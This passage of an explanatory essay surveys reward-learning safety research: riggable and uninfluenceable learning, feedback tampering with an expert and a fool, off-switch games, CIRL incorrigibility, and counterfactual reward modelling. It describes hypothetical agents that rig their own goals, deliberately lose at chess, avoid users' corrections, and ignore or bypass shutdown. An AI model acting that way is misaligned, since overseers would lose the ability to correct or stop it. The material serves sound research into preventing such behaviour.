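The learning process is unriggable for the prior ξ if the average of e(h) over all the histories that might occur,

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) e(h),

is the same for every policy π, and stays so from any point partway through. Otherwise it is riggable. For this child, the average is R_B under the policy of asking the mother and R_D under the policy of asking the father, so the process is riggable.

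The test is whether a rule for adopting goals obeys conservation of expected evidence. A Bayesian's beliefs about facts always do, but a rule for adopting goals might not. In the comments on *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death* (2014), the author gives the example of children for whom taking a cookie becomes wrong when their mother says it is. A child like this knows she would say no, so the child takes the cookie without asking.

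Designers can easily introduce this fault by accident. Armstrong and colleagues mention a program that gives users a secret password while nominally asking them for it. Suppose a bot guards the private part of an online forum, earns a reward for each entitled user it lets in, and checks entitlement by asking for the password. If it can only send the message "please enter the password", it can discover whether a user knows the password but can't change whether they do. If its designers let it send any message, its best policy is to tell everyone the password and then let them in. This is feedback tampering, in which an agent changes the answers it learns from instead of performing better as judged by those answers. Knowing the password worked as a proxy for entitlement until the bot could share it, though one could object that it was always a poor proxy. The designers had changed neither the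 reward nor the check.

### Parents who agree

Now suppose the parents have already agreed on an answer, and the child assigns probability ½ to BB and ½ to DD. Whichever parent it asks, it adopts each reward function with probability ½, so the average is ½R_B + ½R_D and the same rule is now unriggable.

It also passes a stricter test. A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some η, which assigns probabilities over reward functions to each possible world μ, such that for every history h and every reward function R

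P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

In other words, the world determines the right reward function, or at least its probability, and the history is only evidence about which world the agent is in. Here η assigns R_B to BB and R_D to DD. Hearing "banker" from either parent rules out DD, so the right-hand side gives R_B a probability of 1, as the child's rule does. Hearing "doctor" likewise rules out BB, and both give R_D a probability of 1.

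Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. On the right-hand side, only P(μ | h, ξ), the agent's belief about the world, depends on the history. By conservation of expected evidence, averaging this belief over the histories that a policy might produce gives the prior, P(μ | ξ), whatever the policy. The average of the right-hand side is therefore the same for every policy.

CIRL fits this definition if one accepts the game as specified, because θ is fixed before anyone acts. Shah defends CIRL with the same argument in different notation.

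### Parents who toss coins

Suppose instead that each parent would answer by tossing a coin, so each of the four families has probability ¼. The child still adopts each reward function half the time, whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction that it isn't uninfluenceable.

Suppose a suitable η exists. After the history MB, families BB and BD are equally likely, and the child is certain of R_B. So

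½ P(R_B | η, BB) + ½ P(R_B | η, BD) = 1

Since no probability can be more than 1, both of these must equal 1, and R_B is certainly right in family BD. After the history FD, families BD and DD are equally likely, and the child is certain of R_D. By the same reasoning, R_D is certainly right in family BD. R_B and R_D cannot both be certainly right in the same family, so there is no such η. If the parents disagree, the right career isn't settled until the child decides whom to ask.

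In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with drug trials. A drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally has no effect on average, although it affects every patient. Asking the mother instead of the father changes the outcome from doctor to banker in family BD and from banker to doctor in family DB. When these families are equally likely, the two effects cancel. A process is uninfluenceable only if the choice of parent has no effect in any family.

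*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) states that, for any prior, the child's rule is unriggable exactly when P(BD) = P(DB), and uninfluenceable only when both are zero. The last row of this table adds a more ordinary family, in which the parents usually agree.

| Prior over BB, BD, DB, DD | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 1 | riggable |
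| ½, 0, 0, ½ | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| 0.45, 0.06, 0.04, 0.45 | 5.59 | 5.41 | riggable |

### Playing to lose

An unriggable process can still be unsafe, even though the agent cannot push its expected goal in any direction. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a game of chess. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays. On heads, it plays White and gets a reward of 1 if White wins. On tails, it plays Black and gets 1 if White doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can invert its reward function but cannot change the side it will play.

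Either way, the agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward function that favours White, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that inverts its reward will play White when it is rewarded for White losing, and Black when it is rewarded for White winning. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent inverts its reward and deliberately loses. This keeps the overall odds of each goal the same but changes which goal follows each result of the coin flip.

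A household robot can exploit the same gap by not waiting for its owner to choose a task. In *Rigged reward learning*, a robot expects its owner home in an hour and thinks the owner is equally likely to want tidying or cooking. If the robot sets its own task switch at random now, the odds of each task are unchanged and it gains an hour of work, but half the time it will do the wrong job.

### The uninfluenceable twin

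Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that predicts the same observations after every action and has the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore have the same best policies, though the uninfluenceable one may need a different set of possible worlds and a different prior over them. As *Probabilities, weights, sums* (2020) explains, an agent that will learn nothing more about its goal has no reason to distinguish a 50% chance of each of two reward functions from a single reward function that averages them.

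For the parents who toss coins, the twin keeps the same four families but assigns them some odd reward functions:

| Family | Reward function in the twin | Its value when R_B = 10 and R_D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 1½R_B − ½R_D | 14.5 |
| BD or DB | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 |
| DD | 1½R_D − ½R_B | −3.5 |

After the history MB, the child may be in BB or BD. Their reward functions average to R_B, and 14.5 and 5.5 average to 10, as they should. After FD, the child may be in BD or DD, whose reward functions average to R_D, with a value of 1. The other two histories work the same way.

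The proof constructs these mixtures by starting from the average, ½R_B + ½R_D, and adding the shift that each parent's answer would produce. "Banker" shifts it by ½R_B − ½R_D and "doctor" by the opposite amount. In family BB, the shifts add up to R_B − R_D, which gives the first row of the table, while in BD and DB they cancel. Such a construction is always possible with a large enough set of worlds, provided that the expected result doesn't depend on the policy.

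Nobody in the family wants 1½R_B − ½R_D, so the twin matches the child's behaviour without explaining what the parents meant. Applying the same construction to the chess player requires worlds in which the coin would land heads if the agent left its reward alone but tails if the agent inverted it. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), a plain-language introduction to the paper, acknowledges that the larger set of worlds may have to include "impossible" ones. The chess player's twin has the same best policy, so it also throws the game. Uninfluenceability is reassuring only if the worlds are realistic and η picks out facts that people care about.

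*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more natural twin of the child example. A ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. This version has just two worlds, one for each opinion the ghost might have, and the child sees the same answers with the same probabilities as before.

The two stories differ if the child finds a diary. The ghost's diary would change the child's forecast for both parents equally, so the child would gain nothing by choosing which one to ask. But suppose the parents toss coins, and the mother's diary reveals how hers landed. If it landed on banker, the child asks her and gets 10. If it landed on doctor, the child asks the father instead and expects 5.5. Reading the diary first raises the child's expected reward from 5.5 to 7.75. The process was unriggable only because the child knew equally little about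 both parents, whereas an agent that predicts people well in effect already has much of the information such diaries would give it.

### Paying for the preferred answer

The child in the earlier example knows that its mother would say banker and its father would say doctor. Suppose that asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1, whatever the child's career.

| Reward function | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
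|---|---|---|
| R_B | 9 | 10 |
| R_D | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under either reward function. But the child asks the mother, because it compares the 9 it would get as a banker after asking her with the 1 it would get as a doctor after asking the father. It would ask her for any penalty below 9 on doing so.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. An agent does it when some other policy is guaranteed to score higher on every reward function the agent might learn. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. If the expected reward function is the same under both policies, a policy that is certain to score higher on every candidate also scores higher on their average, so the agent would have chosen it.

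They prove, as a kind of converse, that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each reward function with another, in a way that preserves averages, and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. They prove this by finding a point at which two actions lead to different expected reward functions, and then choosing new values. In the child's case, the new R_B could be worth 1 after asking the mother and 2 after asking the father, and the new R_D −1 and 0. Both are higher by 1 after asking the father, yet the child asks the mother, because it then gets 1 as a banker, whereas asking the father would give it 0 as a doctor.

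The theorem shows that a riggable learning process doesn't itself prevent this behavior, so the designers would have to rely on the reward functions happening to have harmless values. It doesn't show that every riggable agent will behave this badly. If banking and medicine were equally rewarding, the child would have no reason to sacrifice anything to get one answer rather than the other.

### Cake or death

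These ideas came from a puzzle named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. In *Cake, or death!* (2012), an agent assigns equal probability to baking people cakes and killing them being the right thing to do. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing to produce. The agent can also ask its programmer first, without penalty.

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will make one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer, for an average of (1 + 3)/2 = 2. So it should ask. A badly designed agent instead judges these future actions by its present, divided values. It counts the cake as 0.5 and the deaths as 1.5, for an average of 1. That is less than the 1.5 it expects from not asking, so it doesn't ask.

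Fixing this mistake leaves another. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer would say "cake". Asking is now worth 1, but not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and kills three people. Not asking keeps its higher value because the agent's values stay evenly divided until it hears the answer.

A commenter proposed solving the problem by including in each possible world what the programmer would say if asked, and not just what actually happens. This works when there is one programmer with one answer, because an agent that could predict "cake" would know that it was in a cake world whether or not it asked. It is a small version of the argument for the proper Bayesian agent. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016) also uses cake or death as a test case, and models ethical learning as a POMDP. The commenter's proposal doesn't solve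 the child's problem. The child's four families already include the answers that it will never hear, but its learning process is still riggable if the parents disagree in a predictable way, because a complete description of the world doesn't determine whose answer should count.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives the general problem its name. An agent that can predict how people will answer may let its current values decide which values it acquires. It might choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or ask a leading question. To prevent this, Armstrong first proposes "conservation of expected ethics". If C(u) means that u is the correct set of values, then for every u and every action a,

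E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

This rules out the silent killing, but it isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and only one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. It plans to make whichever is easy, for an expected value of 1.5. Then a reliable source says that the right thing to make is the hard one. The agent still gives cake and death even odds, so the equation holds, but it will now make just one item, worth 1. It would rather not have heard, and has a motive to avoid or silence the speaker. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact h:

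E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

An agent that satisfies this condition already knows that death is wrong if death turns out to be easy, so it gains nothing by avoiding the remark. The chess player violates the condition when h is the result of the coin toss. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* (2017) has an early version of the definition of uninfluenceable. It explicitly links rigging to the agent that avoids a predictable answer, and influence without rigging to the agent that avoids the remark about the hard task.

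Armstrong was unsure how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition, so he also proposed compensating the agent for changes to its values. When the agent switches from values u to values v, it loses the amount it expects to earn under v and gains the amount it would have expected under u had the switch failed. Suppose a robot expects 5 from tidying and 3 from cooking. After a switch to cooking, its total is the cooking reward − 3 + 5, which it expects to be 5, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the switch. The drawback is that the agent will sacrifice anything its future self might value for a tiny gain now. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses a related construction. It rewards each action by what the action would be worth if the agent rejected updates to its goal, even if the agent accepts them, and adds a small bonus for accepting them.

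Compensation makes an agent indifferent to the answer, but it doesn't settle whom the agent should ask. *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* (2016) describes a world with 100 Happy Harrys, who all say "cake", and one Gory Gertrude, who says "death". Death is easier for the agent to provide. Before it asks anyone, it must create the next generation of 1,000 people, in any mixture of Harrys and Gertrudes. Making it ask a random person wouldn't help much, because it could raise the chance of hearing "death" from 1% to 91% by creating only Gertrudes.

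### Passing both tests

An uninfluenceable process can still learn the wrong thing. *Reward function learning* (2018) points out that if "find out what the adult wants and do it" is uninfluenceable, then so is "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite". A process that never learns anything is also uninfluenceable.

*Learning and manipulating learning* gives an example in which the more careful method fails the tests. An agent wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and meets two guards, one who always tells the truth and one who always lies. If it immediately asks a guard at random and believes the answer, the process counts as learning in the formal sense, even though the agent may well have asked the liar. If it first makes sure which guard is truthful and only then asks that guard, the process is riggable. An agent that finds death easier, and expects the truthful guard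 to say "cake", can stop investigating just before it is sure, so that it never has to ask. It could also use the delay to gain control of the guard.

A reader of that post raised a more serious objection. If a process always arrives at a reward function that rewards the agent when its human teacher smiles, no action can change the result, so the process is uninfluenceable. But the agent has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The test prevents the agent from manipulating people to choose its goal, but not from manipulating them to achieve it.

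Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable. To pass the tests, designers must therefore also settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They do offer a counterfactual construction that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. *Reward function learning* suggests that designers might instead accept a little rigging in return for other benefits, if they could measure and control it. The child gains 9 × (P(BD) − P(DB)) by asking the mother instead of the father, which is 9 when the parents are certain to disagree and 0.18 in the family that usually agrees. The child would give up at most this amount to get the answer from its mother.

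## Learning from an expert and a fool

The child's parents had equal authority over its career, so neither could mislead the child. In 2019 Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter devised a case in which one informant tells the truth and the other approves of everything. The case appears in an early version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021).

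The agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. It doesn't know whether the user wants rocks, diamonds, both or neither. It can ask an expert, who reports the user's values truthfully. It can also ask a fool, who says that rocks and diamonds are both good.

A small version has one rock and one diamond. Each is independently worth +1 or −1 to the user with equal probability, and the agent consults one informant before it collects anything. If it consults the expert, it collects whatever is worth +1 and leaves the rest. Each object then contributes ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ on average, for a total of 1. If it consults the fool and believes the answer, it collects both objects and records a reward of 2. But the fool's answer carried no information, so each object is still worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 on average. The user therefore gets 0 on average, the same as if the agent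 had not moved.

### Taking answers at face value

Many systems that learn from feedback use a reward model, a program that estimates a reward function from the answers so far. The simplest way for an agent to plan with one is to predict, for each policy, what will happen in the world and what answers it will receive. The agent then feeds the predicted answers to the reward model, scores the predicted events with the resulting reward function, and picks the policy with the highest score.

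Once such an agent has learned how the two informants answer, it expects a value of 1 from asking the expert and 2 from asking the fool, so it asks the fool. This is feedback tampering. The learning process is riggable because the agent's choice of informant changes the value it will, on average, learn to assign to a rock, which is 0 if it asks the expert and 1 if it asks the fool. Its predictions are all correct, but it has the same fault as Taylor's agent with two models of one person, since it knows that the fool will approve of anything and still counts the approval as evidence.

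Everitt and Hutter trace the incentive with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of which parts of a decision problem can affect which others. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one shape to another means that the one can influence the other, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. For the agent that takes answers at face value, the diagram contains both of these paths:

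action → state → reward

action → state → feedback → reward

An agent can earn reward along the short path by pushing a diamond into the goal area, or along the long path by walking over to the fool, whose approval raises the score of whatever the agent collects. The user benefits only from the short path.

Two rules let us use the diagram to rule out incentives. First, the agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward. Second, if every path from that thing to a reward passes through one of the agent's later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence it is to make it more informative. The rules cannot prove that an incentive is present, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible. For example, if the fool happened to give the same answers as the expert, the long path would still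 be in the diagram but would do no harm.

### Planning by the current estimate

One way to keep the agent from taking the long path is to have it score its plans using only the answers it has already heard. At time t, it scores every future state by the reward function that the answers D₁ to Dₜ imply, even though it may hear more later. Visiting the fool then no longer raises any score, so the agent has no reason to do it.

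The agent has no reason to visit the expert either. Suppose it begins the small version with an estimate of 0 for each object. Every plan scores 0, including asking the expert and acting on the answer, which would be worth 1 to the user. The agent therefore learns only from informants it happens to meet, and if it meets the fool, it believes the fool. It can also waste effort by filling the goal area with rocks and then having to clear them out when its estimates change.

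In return, the user can correct the agent. The 2021 version of the paper has a map on which the agent starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. If it passes the user, it gets the right one, which favours diamonds. The agent can also step on two tiles that flip the values of rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent uses the tiles to make both valuable, and collects both. An agent that plans by its current reward function, and ignores that the function may change, walks past the user in the course of its work, gets the correction and gathers diamonds.

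This works only if the agent is inattentive. If the agent foresees that a correction will make it pursue diamonds, but still scores outcomes by its current reward function, it expects to gather fewer rocks if it meets the user, so it goes around the user and gathers rocks.

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Everitt and Hutter consider the inattentive planner only weakly corrigible, because it accepts corrections but has no incentive to preserve the user's ability to make them. If the easiest route to a rock ran through the cable that carries the user's instructions, nothing in the planner's scoring would make it avoid the cable.

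### Inferring θ

CIRL belongs to a different family of designs, in which the agent treats the answers as evidence about the user's actual reward function, θ. Its answer model can be written P(D | θ, S), where D is the answer and S is the agent's state. For each policy, the agent predicts the states and answers, updates its belief about θ after each answer, and scores the states by their expected reward under that belief.

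In the diagram, the arrows into the reward now come from the state and from θ. No arrow comes from the feedback. An answer can still affect the reward, but only by changing what the agent does next, so by the rule about later actions the agent's only reason to influence an answer is to make it more informative. With a correct answer model, Bayes' rule gives for the rock

P(good | expert approves) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

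P(good | fool approves) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = ½

The agent expects to gain 1 from visiting the expert and 0 from visiting the fool, so it would give up any amount less than 1 to reach the expert and nothing to reach the fool.

Everitt and Hutter also work through a version in which one goal is easier than the other. The user wants diamonds, and the expert has already said so. The agent has two moves left. Trying to get a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, while trying to get a rock always succeeds. This fool always answers "rock". The agent can try for a diamond twice, or it can ask the fool once and collect one rock. The designs value the two plans as follows.

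| Design | Try for a diamond twice | Ask the fool, then collect a rock |
|---|---|---|
| Takes answers at face value | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plans by its current estimate | 0.5 | 0 |
| Infers θ with a correct answer model | 0.5 | 0 |

These figures don't capture an advantage that the agent inferring θ has over the inattentive planner. The agent expects to learn from the user, so it has a reason to keep the user able to answer. It also has a reason to hesitate before doing anything hard to reverse, such as building a second agent that won't take corrections, because it expects its beliefs to change.

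Everitt and colleagues list three assumptions behind this result. The answers must not themselves change the state of the world, must give information only about θ, and must not directly affect the reward. If the user enjoys giving praise, for instance, the agent has a reason to obtain praise other than learning. Even when all three assumptions hold, the agent has an incentive to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues point out that it might forcibly interrogate the user to get it.

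### Who supplies the answer model

Everything now depends on P(D | θ, S), which the agent can't learn from the answers. It can learn what the fool will say from hearing it, but it never observes θ or the reward θ determines, so it has nothing to check the fool's approval against.

Suppose the expert objects to the rock and the fool approves of it. Perhaps the fool approves of everything, or perhaps the expert is prejudiced against rocks. As with the two explanations of the heroin answers, no further answer could show which is right. The agent would side with the expert if the designer told it to distrust people who approve of everything, but that assumption would come from the designer.

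Papers on CIRL usually suggest deriving the answer model from the assumption that people act more or less rationally on what they want. Everitt and colleagues object that this fails for the answers that matter most here, the ones the agent has tampered with, because there is no reason to expect those answers to look like a rational person's attempt to get what they want.

Now let the designer make a natural mistake and write one answer model for people in general. Everitt and Hutter give the case in which the agent assigns the same credibility to the expert and the fool, and say that it may then ask both and average their answers. Some invented numbers show how far wrong this can go. Suppose the agent assumes that any informant is right about any object 80% of the time. (If it assumed that both were always right, the first disagreement would be an event of probability zero, and Bayes' rule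 would give no answer.)

Before it asks, the agent expects the informant to approve of the rock half the time. Approval would raise its belief that the rock is good to 0.8, making the rock's expected value 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Since it expects approval only half the time, the agent expects to gain 0.3 per object, or 0.6 for the two, from either informant, so it visits the nearer one. The user gets 1 on average if that is the expert and 0 if it is the fool.

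Suppose the rock is bad, and the agent asks both about it. The fool approves and the expert objects, so their answers cancel and the agent's belief returns to one half. If the agent asks the fool three times and treats each answer as fresh evidence, the odds that the rock is good rise to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. The expert's objection then cuts them to 16 to 1, and the agent puts the rock in the goal area, 94% confident that it is good.

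This agent isn't manipulating anyone. It expects the fool to object half the time, so it has no preference for the fool, as Christiano and Taylor would predict. It also obeys conservation of expected evidence. But a user who ends up with the unwanted rock may not care much whether the agent sought out a bad source or couldn't recognise one.

Everitt and Hutter propose giving the agent one advantage of the inattentive planner. The designers can still edit the answer model, but the agent plans as if nobody ever will, so it has no reason to resist edits. They say that without a provision like this, an agent that infers θ may not be even weakly corrigible. The proposal seems sound but incomplete, because someone still has to notice that the answer model is wrong.

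### How the 2021 version regrouped the problems

The 2019 version treats three problems separately: the agent might alter its reward function's code, tamper with the feedback that trains the reward function, or corrupt the reward function's inputs, for instance by taping a picture of a diamond over its own camera. The 2021 version, which added Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors, merges the first two into "reward function tampering". An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences that function by breaking one of the conditions under which the designers expected to get the right reward function.

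The map with the user and the two tiles replaced the expert and the fool. Its conditions are that the agent doesn't step on the tiles and doesn't walk around the user, so avoiding a correction counts as tampering, just as rewriting the code does. This change is useful because both behaviours leave the agent with a reward function the designers never intended. But whether a behaviour is tampering now depends on what the designers were relying on, and the same behaviour on the same map might not count as tampering under other conditions.

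The 2021 version also renames the design that infers θ "direct learning". It presents direct learning and counterfactual reward modelling as two ways to make a learning process uninfluenceable in Armstrong's sense. Counterfactual reward modelling evaluates the agent using the answers it would have received under a fixed default policy.

### Would the agent let someone switch it off?

A wrong answer model is less worrying if the human can turn the agent off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent that is uncertain about the human's reward function would let the human do this. The agent is considering an action whose value to the human, U, is known only to the human. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, or switch itself off for a value of 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the switch.

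Suppose the agent thinks U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits, a rational human will allow the action when U is 10 and stop it when U is −10, so waiting is worth 6. The agent gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. In general, its gain over the better of the other two options is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }

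which is never negative, and is positive whenever the agent thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Here it is the smaller of 6 and 4. The agent treats the press of the switch as information, and a decision-maker never loses on average by getting free information before deciding.

Humans make mistakes, however. If this human presses the wrong way a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and once e exceeds 0.4 the agent does better to act without asking. An agent that is certain about U would bypass any human who might get it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think this is always bad. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful.

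They also point out that in their game the agent can learn about U only from the human's decision. An agent with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it will learn the human's real preferences. The expert and the fool illustrate the second possibility.

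Deference can fail even with a perfectly rational human if the agent knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on version 1 and −1 on version 2. New code is worth 5 on version 2 but −5 on version 1, because it crashes the system.

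If the agent always asks, the human's best rule is to say yes only on version 2, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Here the agent bypasses the human for the human's benefit, and its model of the human is correct. Garber and colleagues prove that telling the human more sometimes makes the agent defer less.

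### The sign error

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies these effects using an agent with one mistake in its code. The agent chooses between a cautious action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 if θ = 0 or −50 if θ = 1, with both values of θ equally likely. The human, who knows θ, recommends an action. The agent then updates its belief about θ and decides.

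In one case out of ten, the programmers get a sign wrong, and the agent computes the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, it does this when θ is 1 and loses 50, which subtracts 2.5 from the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

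Carey then adds an off switch that the human can use once the agent has begun the risky action. The faulty agent expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from shutting down, so it ignores the instruction to shut down. It may do this even after correctly inferring that θ is 1. It is uncertain about θ but not about the formula that uses θ, so the human's answers cannot correct an error in the formula.

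The theorem about waiting is still true, but it assumes that the agent's beliefs about the human's reward are right, and a faulty prior would cause the same trouble as a faulty sign. Carey argues that an off switch shouldn't depend on this assumption, because people want one for when something else has failed.

An agent hard-coded to obey shutdown orders does better. The human can recommend the cautious action and then order a shutdown if the agent doesn't take it. That yields 1 when the agent is sound and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty agent will avoid the button if it finds a route around it. Carey tries to remove this incentive by rewarding the agent for shutting down. If the reward is large, the sound agent also shuts itself down, and the human gets nothing. If the reward equals what the agent would have expected from carrying on, the agent accepts the button when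 avoiding it has a slight disadvantage, and avoids it when doing so has a slight benefit, such as letting it reuse the button's parts.

Smitha Milli and colleagues propose that the agent check its own model before trusting it. The agent obeys the human for a trial period and tests whether its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the human permanently. Carey gives a counterexample in which the agent's software records a better action and a worse one as the same action. The human always orders the better one, so the agent's predictions look perfect, but after the trial it always takes the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the agent will never shut down after the trial.

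*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate over whether conditional obedience of this kind is a feature, as Milli and colleagues held, or a bug, as Carey did. The car that overrules a toddler and the faulty agent that overrules its operator both act on a confident estimate of what the human wants, and neither can tell from that estimate whether it is the faulty one. This seems to favour Carey's view where a mistake would be very harmful. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even when the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong, together with an agent that has a slight reason to keep the module. Carey thought that such a system was feasible within CIRL but did not build one.

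*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further in separating safety from the task. It proves that no single reward function can meet five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment where the agent can shut down or rewrite its own rewards. It instead gives the agent several reward functions in strict order of priority, with the task last, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for resisting a shutdown.

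## Counterfactual reward modelling and the sealed envelope

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and they introduce it with an envelope. A designer could tell a new agent to maximise one of these:

- the reward function that was in this envelope an hour ago
- the reward function that will be in this envelope in an hour
- the reward function that would have been in this envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on

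If the agent has to maximise whatever reward function will be in the envelope, it can put in an easy one and wait, so the process is riggable. But the agent can't change what was in the envelope an hour ago or what would have been there without its involvement. It could still add a note of its own, but it would learn nothing from that note about what somebody else would have written.

If the agent is told to use what was in the envelope an hour ago, people have to finish writing before it starts. Everitt and colleagues recall a proposal of this kind by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people write down their values, hide the envelope and leave the agent to work out what they wrote. Telling the agent to use what would have been in the envelope is more flexible, because people can go on forming their answers while the agent works. Counterfactual reward modelling is based on this second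 instruction. It judges the agent by the reward function the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy.

### The formula

The default policy, π, is a way of behaving that the designers trust. For each possible world μ, the agent works out which histories π could lead to and what the original learning process ρ would conclude from each of them. It then averages these conclusions:

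P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, so the formula gives the η that the definition of "uninfluenceable" requires, no matter how riggable ρ was. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so it weights the results by its current beliefs about the world, P(μ | h, ξ).

Suppose the child's default policy is to ask its mother. The formula assigns R_B to the families BB and BD, and R_D to DB and DD. A child who knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor" has the banker's reward function before speaking to anyone, and asking its father wouldn't change that. If the parents toss coins, a child who hears "doctor" from its father still thinks BD and DD equally likely, so it remains evenly divided between the careers and has to ask its mother.

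The formula also solves the problem of the chess player that inverts its reward so that it can lose on purpose. If the default policy leaves the reward alone and the coin lands heads, the agent gets the reward function that favours White, even if it tried to invert it. The agent is playing White, so its best plan is to win.

### Planning with imagined answers

Everitt and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm in the 2019 version of their paper. The agent evaluates each plan as follows:

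1. It predicts the states and the answers that the plan would produce.
2. It uses this whole record to infer θ.
3. It imagines that it had followed the default policy instead, and predicts the answers it would have received.
4. It gives the imagined answers to a simple reward model, which takes them at face value.
5. It uses the resulting reward function to score the states from step 1.

On the map with the expert and the fool, the default policy stays in the left half, where the agent can meet only the expert. Suppose the agent considers visiting the fool and then collecting one rock and one diamond, each equally likely to be good or bad. It correctly predicts that the fool will approve of both, but it scores them by what the expert would have said, so the plan is worth 0 on average. Visiting the expert and collecting only what the expert approves of is worth 1.

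The agent can still use real answers, because they are evidence about the imagined ones. Like an agent that infers θ directly, it has no reason to influence an answer except to make it more informative. The two designs behave differently when the answer model is wrong.

### What becomes of the answer model

An agent that infers θ directly and trusts everyone equally can let the fool's repeated approvals outweigh the expert's objection. Once a counterfactual agent has heard the expert's objection, the fool's approvals no longer matter, because the expert's answer is the one the agent would have received under the default policy.

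The problem returns in the middle steps if the agent has heard only the fool. Suppose the agent assumes that everyone is right 80% of the time. After the fool approves of the rock, the agent believes the rock is good with probability 0.8, and predicts that the expert would approve with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. It therefore values the rock at 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. The correct value is 0, since the fool approves of everything.

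However, the agent can discover this error by consulting both informants about many objects, because it will find that the expert agrees with the fool's approval half the time, not 68%. No amount of observation would reveal θ in the same way. This is why Everitt and colleagues say in the 2021 version that the counterfactual design avoids having to specify an answer model, provided that answers are produced the same way in the real and imagined worlds and that the agent can learn how. The 2019 version claims only that the design may be less sensitive to some mistakes in the answer model. This weaker claim seems safer, because the agent can't check its predictions about people it has never observed under the default policy.

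The method also changes the outcome of the heroin case, where two explanations of the person's answers fitted all the evidence. Suppose the default policy is to ask before giving any drug. Under both explanations, the person would say no. The reward model treats that answer as the person's actual preference, so the agent withholds heroin whatever its prior.

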